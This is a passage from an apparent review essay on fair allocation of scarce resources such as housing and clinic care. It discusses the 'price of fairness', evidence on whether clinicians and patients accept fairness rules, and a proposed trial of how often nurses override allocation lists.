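Equal access to housing can still lead to unequal results. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2023) reports that racial groups in Los Angeles received housing at equal rates, but Black people in the most supportive type of housing returned to homelessness more often than others. The paper proposes a rule that estimates how well each person would do with each type of help, then subtracts a penalty based on how scarce that type is. The person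 joins the queue for the type with the highest score. To make the rule fairer, Tang and colleagues adjust the penalties for different groups.

The proposed policies would raise the rate at which people leave homelessness by an estimated 5.16%, or about 500 more people a year. Making access or results equal by race would reduce this gain very little, by the same calculations.

### The same decision for patients in the same condition

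A lottery can treat one patient and turn away another in the same condition. Demiray, Güneş and Örmeci (2020), in *Modeling and Optimizing Resource Allocation Decisions through Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, rule this out as unfair. In their model of patients with several chronic diseases, a clinic can give extra care to 40% of patients at a time, and must offer it either to everyone in a given state of health or to nobody in that state.

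Requiring a clinic to treat either all or none of the patients in the same state of health reduced the total benefit by between 3.8% and 8.4% in 21 simulated cases, with an average of 5.75%, compared with a rule that allowed it to treat some of them. The loss comes from unused places. Suppose a clinic has 20 places and two groups of 15 patients, each in a different state of health. It can treat only one group, so 5 places stay empty. The loss tended to be larger when the clinic was less sure how patients' health would change, because the plan had to stay within capacity in every scenario considered.

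Filling the five places by lottery would help five more people but break this rule. One doctor in the dialysis interviews had to choose arbitrarily between similar patients, but few clinicians would leave a machine idle to avoid such a choice.

### Measuring the price of fairness

Demiray and colleagues express their loss as a "price of fairness", a general measure that Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced in 2011:

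$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{H_{\text{max}} - H_{\text{fair}}}{H_{\text{max}}}$$

Here $H_{\text{max}}$ is the total under the best rule without the fairness requirement, and $H_{\text{fair}}$ is the total under the best rule with it. Unlike the share of benefit kept, this measure includes the health people would have had without any treatment. If a fair rule keeps a share $s$ of the benefit, the two are related by

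$$\text{price of fairness} = (1 - s) \times \frac{H_{\text{max}} - H_{\text{none}}}{H_{\text{max}}}$$

The price of fairness can be much smaller than the share of treatment benefit lost. Suppose 90 of 100 patients would be well without treatment, 100 under the benefit-maximizing rule and 95 under a fair rule. The price of fairness is only 5%, but the fair rule loses half of the benefit treatment could have achieved. In the example with two groups, the Nash rule loses 25% of the benefit, but its price of fairness is 15%.

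The published percentages therefore can't show which kind of fairness is cheapest.

| Rule | Reported loss | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|
| SoftFair | 7% | The gain from a Whittle-type ranking |
| Maximin and Nash, phone-message program | Up to 15% | Apparently the total under the Whittle rule |
| Same decision for the same condition | 3.8% to 8.4% | The total under the best rule that can treat some patients in a state and not others |
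| Proportional to merit | Not reported | – |

The researchers also used different patients and different amounts of treatment. Even SoftFair and ProbFair, which both report the share of benefit kept for sleep apnea patients, are hard to compare, because SoftFair had 10 treatments for 100 patients while ProbFair had 20, and SoftFair doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum. A useful comparison would test every rule on the same patients with the same number of treatments, and report both the benefit lost and how often the least-treated patient got a turn.

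### Where the claim about acceptance comes from

A loss of a few percent might be worth it if clinicians were more willing to use the fairer rule. Herlihy and colleagues write that fairness-aware decision support "can improve acceptability", and Li and Varakantham make nearly the same claim in their paper on SoftFair. The papers cite the same two articles, and neither tests the claim.

Rajkomar and colleagues (2018) offer a guide to designing machine learning that makes health care more equal. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, describe it as a useful overview of how to put egalitarian ideals into practice through equal patient outcomes, equal performance and equal allocation of resources. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) discusses obstacles to using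 AI in medicine, including barriers to adoption. The Rajkomar and Kelly articles may give reasons to expect that fairness would help win clinicians' acceptance, but they can't show that it does, because neither is an experiment.

"Fairness" also often means something different in research on medical AI. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (2025) gives the example of two patients with similar conditions whose treatments lead to similar outcomes, despite differences such as race. A benefit ranking could meet this standard and still leave the same patients untreated every day, so evidence that clinicians want unbiased algorithms would not show that they want a minimum guarantee.

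Tang and colleagues likewise argue that policymakers and the community will adopt and trust a housing system only if it is fair. This is plausible, especially where officials have already made racial equity a priority. About half of the physicians in the screening surveys preferred the equal test, and they would plausibly also prefer a rule that includes everyone.

But a fairness rule could also put clinicians off, for example by using a lottery or by giving calls to patients who are doing well while sicker ones wait.

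### What patients and the public want

The nearest evidence comes from patients, who might be subject to such rules. For *Prioritization of surgical patients during the COVID-19 pandemic and beyond*, van Alphen, Sülz and colleagues (2023) interviewed 15 patients at a Rotterdam hospital that had developed a model to rank operations by how much health patients would lose by waiting. The interviewer described two imaginary patients, one with breast cancer and one with an irregular heartbeat, and asked participants who should go first and what they thought of using the model.

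Participants generally liked the idea, with some conditions. They wanted the model to be simple, the data to be trustworthy, and similar patients to face the same standards, whatever their status. They also thought doctors should understand the model and be able to depart from it. One participant said it "should not be a black box".

Some of their views support a benefit ranking. They thought the effect of delay on survival and quality of life was very important, and some worried about spending so much on one patient that many others would go without. But they also wanted to consider waiting time, including how often the hospital had already postponed someone's operation. One participant thought that a patient with severe arterial disease might deserve priority after three cancellations, but the Whittle index does not account for previous cancellations.

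These wishes can conflict. A lottery may treat similar patients differently, and a rule that maximizes the product of group results is hard to explain in a consultation. A guarantee such as "nobody waits more than six weeks" is easier to understand, though van Alphen and colleagues did not ask about one. Their participants were volunteers with a median age of 65. Nearly half belonged to the hospital's patient council and only four had clinical jobs, so the interviews are not evidence of what doctors and nurses would accept.

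Impartiality may not be enough to make people accept a process. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where a manager would decide and one where an AI would. On average, participants thought the AI would be more impartial, but 77% preferred the manager. They also thought a person would be more likely to hire them, and one explained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm".

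In a second study, 369 people chose between an impartial AI and a biased human for decisions about hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans.

| The human's bias | Chose the human |
|---|---|
| In the participant's favor | 63% |
| Unknown direction | 37% |
| Against the participant | 19% |

In the experiment, people valued impartiality most when bias would hurt them. If clinicians think similarly on behalf of their patients, a doctor who argues well for hers may prefer a process she can influence. However, none of the choices involved health care, and the experiment varied who made the decision and whether that person was biased, not how the rule shared out the places.

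### A fair list and a fair result

Grote and Keeling argue that fairness matters morally in the clinician's final decision, not in the algorithm's recommendation. Their main example is an algorithm that measures knee pain from X-rays. The standard X-ray grade comes from research done several decades ago on white British people, and it misses some of the pain that Black patients report. Researchers trained the algorithm on a more diverse group of patients, and it accounted for more of this pain.

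Grote and Keeling suppose that the algorithm is more accurate for Black patients than for white ones. It would fail common statistical tests of fairness, but clinicians who knew about the difference and corrected for it could still use it to make fairer diagnoses.

A fair algorithm can still lead to unfair decisions when people depart from its scores. In one experiment, participants who saw an algorithm's risk scores for criminal defendants often adjusted them, raising the risk for Black defendants and lowering it for white ones.

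Nurses' choices can weaken a minimum guarantee, or give patients regular turns without one. Suppose a clinic's software gives every patient at least a 5% chance of a call each day, but nurses skip half of the patients who are on the list only because of the guarantee. Those patients' real chance is about 2.5%. Now suppose the software has no guarantee and lists the same 20 patients every day, ranked by benefit. If nurses could replace 2 of them each day with the patients who had waited longest, each of the 80 patients left off the list would get a call every 40 days.

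Letting nurses override the algorithm might therefore achieve some of what a fairness rule would, and people are more willing to use an algorithm that they can adjust. But nurses could also use the two places for patients they like or patients who complain, leaving out the same people as before. Grote and Keeling also write about diagnosis, where helping one patient usually takes nothing from another. To judge whether an allocation is fair, a clinic has to look at who received treatment over weeks or months, not at single decisions.

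### A trial of fairness and acceptance

None of these studies varied the fairness of an allocation rule and then measured whether clinicians used it. Kelly and colleagues call randomized trials the gold standard for evidence about medical AI but add that such trials may not always be appropriate. A nurse phone-call program would be a practical place to run one, because a missed call is rarely fatal and software can record every call.

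The trial could assign 32 teams of nurses at random to four versions of the same list:

| | Told to follow the list | Told they may replace two names a day |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefit ranking** | 8 teams | 8 teams |
| **Benefit ranking with a minimum guarantee** | 8 teams | 8 teams |

All the nurses would receive the same evidence about how accurate the predictions are, along with a plain description of their rule that doesn't use the word "fair". They would also see which patients had gone longest without a call. Nurses in every group could still call someone else, and the software would record whom they called.

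The main result would be how often nurses departed from the list beyond any replacements they were allowed. A separate anonymous survey would measure whether they thought the rule was ethical. Patients' health would show whether the overrides did harm. The record of calls would show whether nurses who abandoned the ranking gave everyone a turn, chose the sickest or favored particular patients.

The earlier formula for when a guarantee pays for itself assumed that nobody would abandon the guaranteed rule. If nurses switch to round-robin a fraction $f_g$ of the time under that rule and a fraction $f$ of the time under the benefit ranking, the guarantee produces more health only if

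$$g - f_g\,(g - s) > 1 - f\,(1 - s)$$

In the simulation, round-robin keeps 57% of the benefit ($s$) and the smallest guarantee keeps 89% ($g$). At those shares, nurses who abandon the benefit ranking for round-robin 40% of the time keep about 83% of the benefit. The guarantee would do better only if nurses abandoned it less than about 19% of the time. If departure rates varied between teams with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, comparing 16 teams under each rule would have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 19%. Detecting a difference in health would probably take many more teams.

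If letting nurses replace two names reduced departures as much as adding a guarantee to the rule, the clinic could allow the replacements and check each month that the neglected patients were getting calls. If only the guarantee reduced departures, that would be direct evidence for Herlihy and colleagues' claim.
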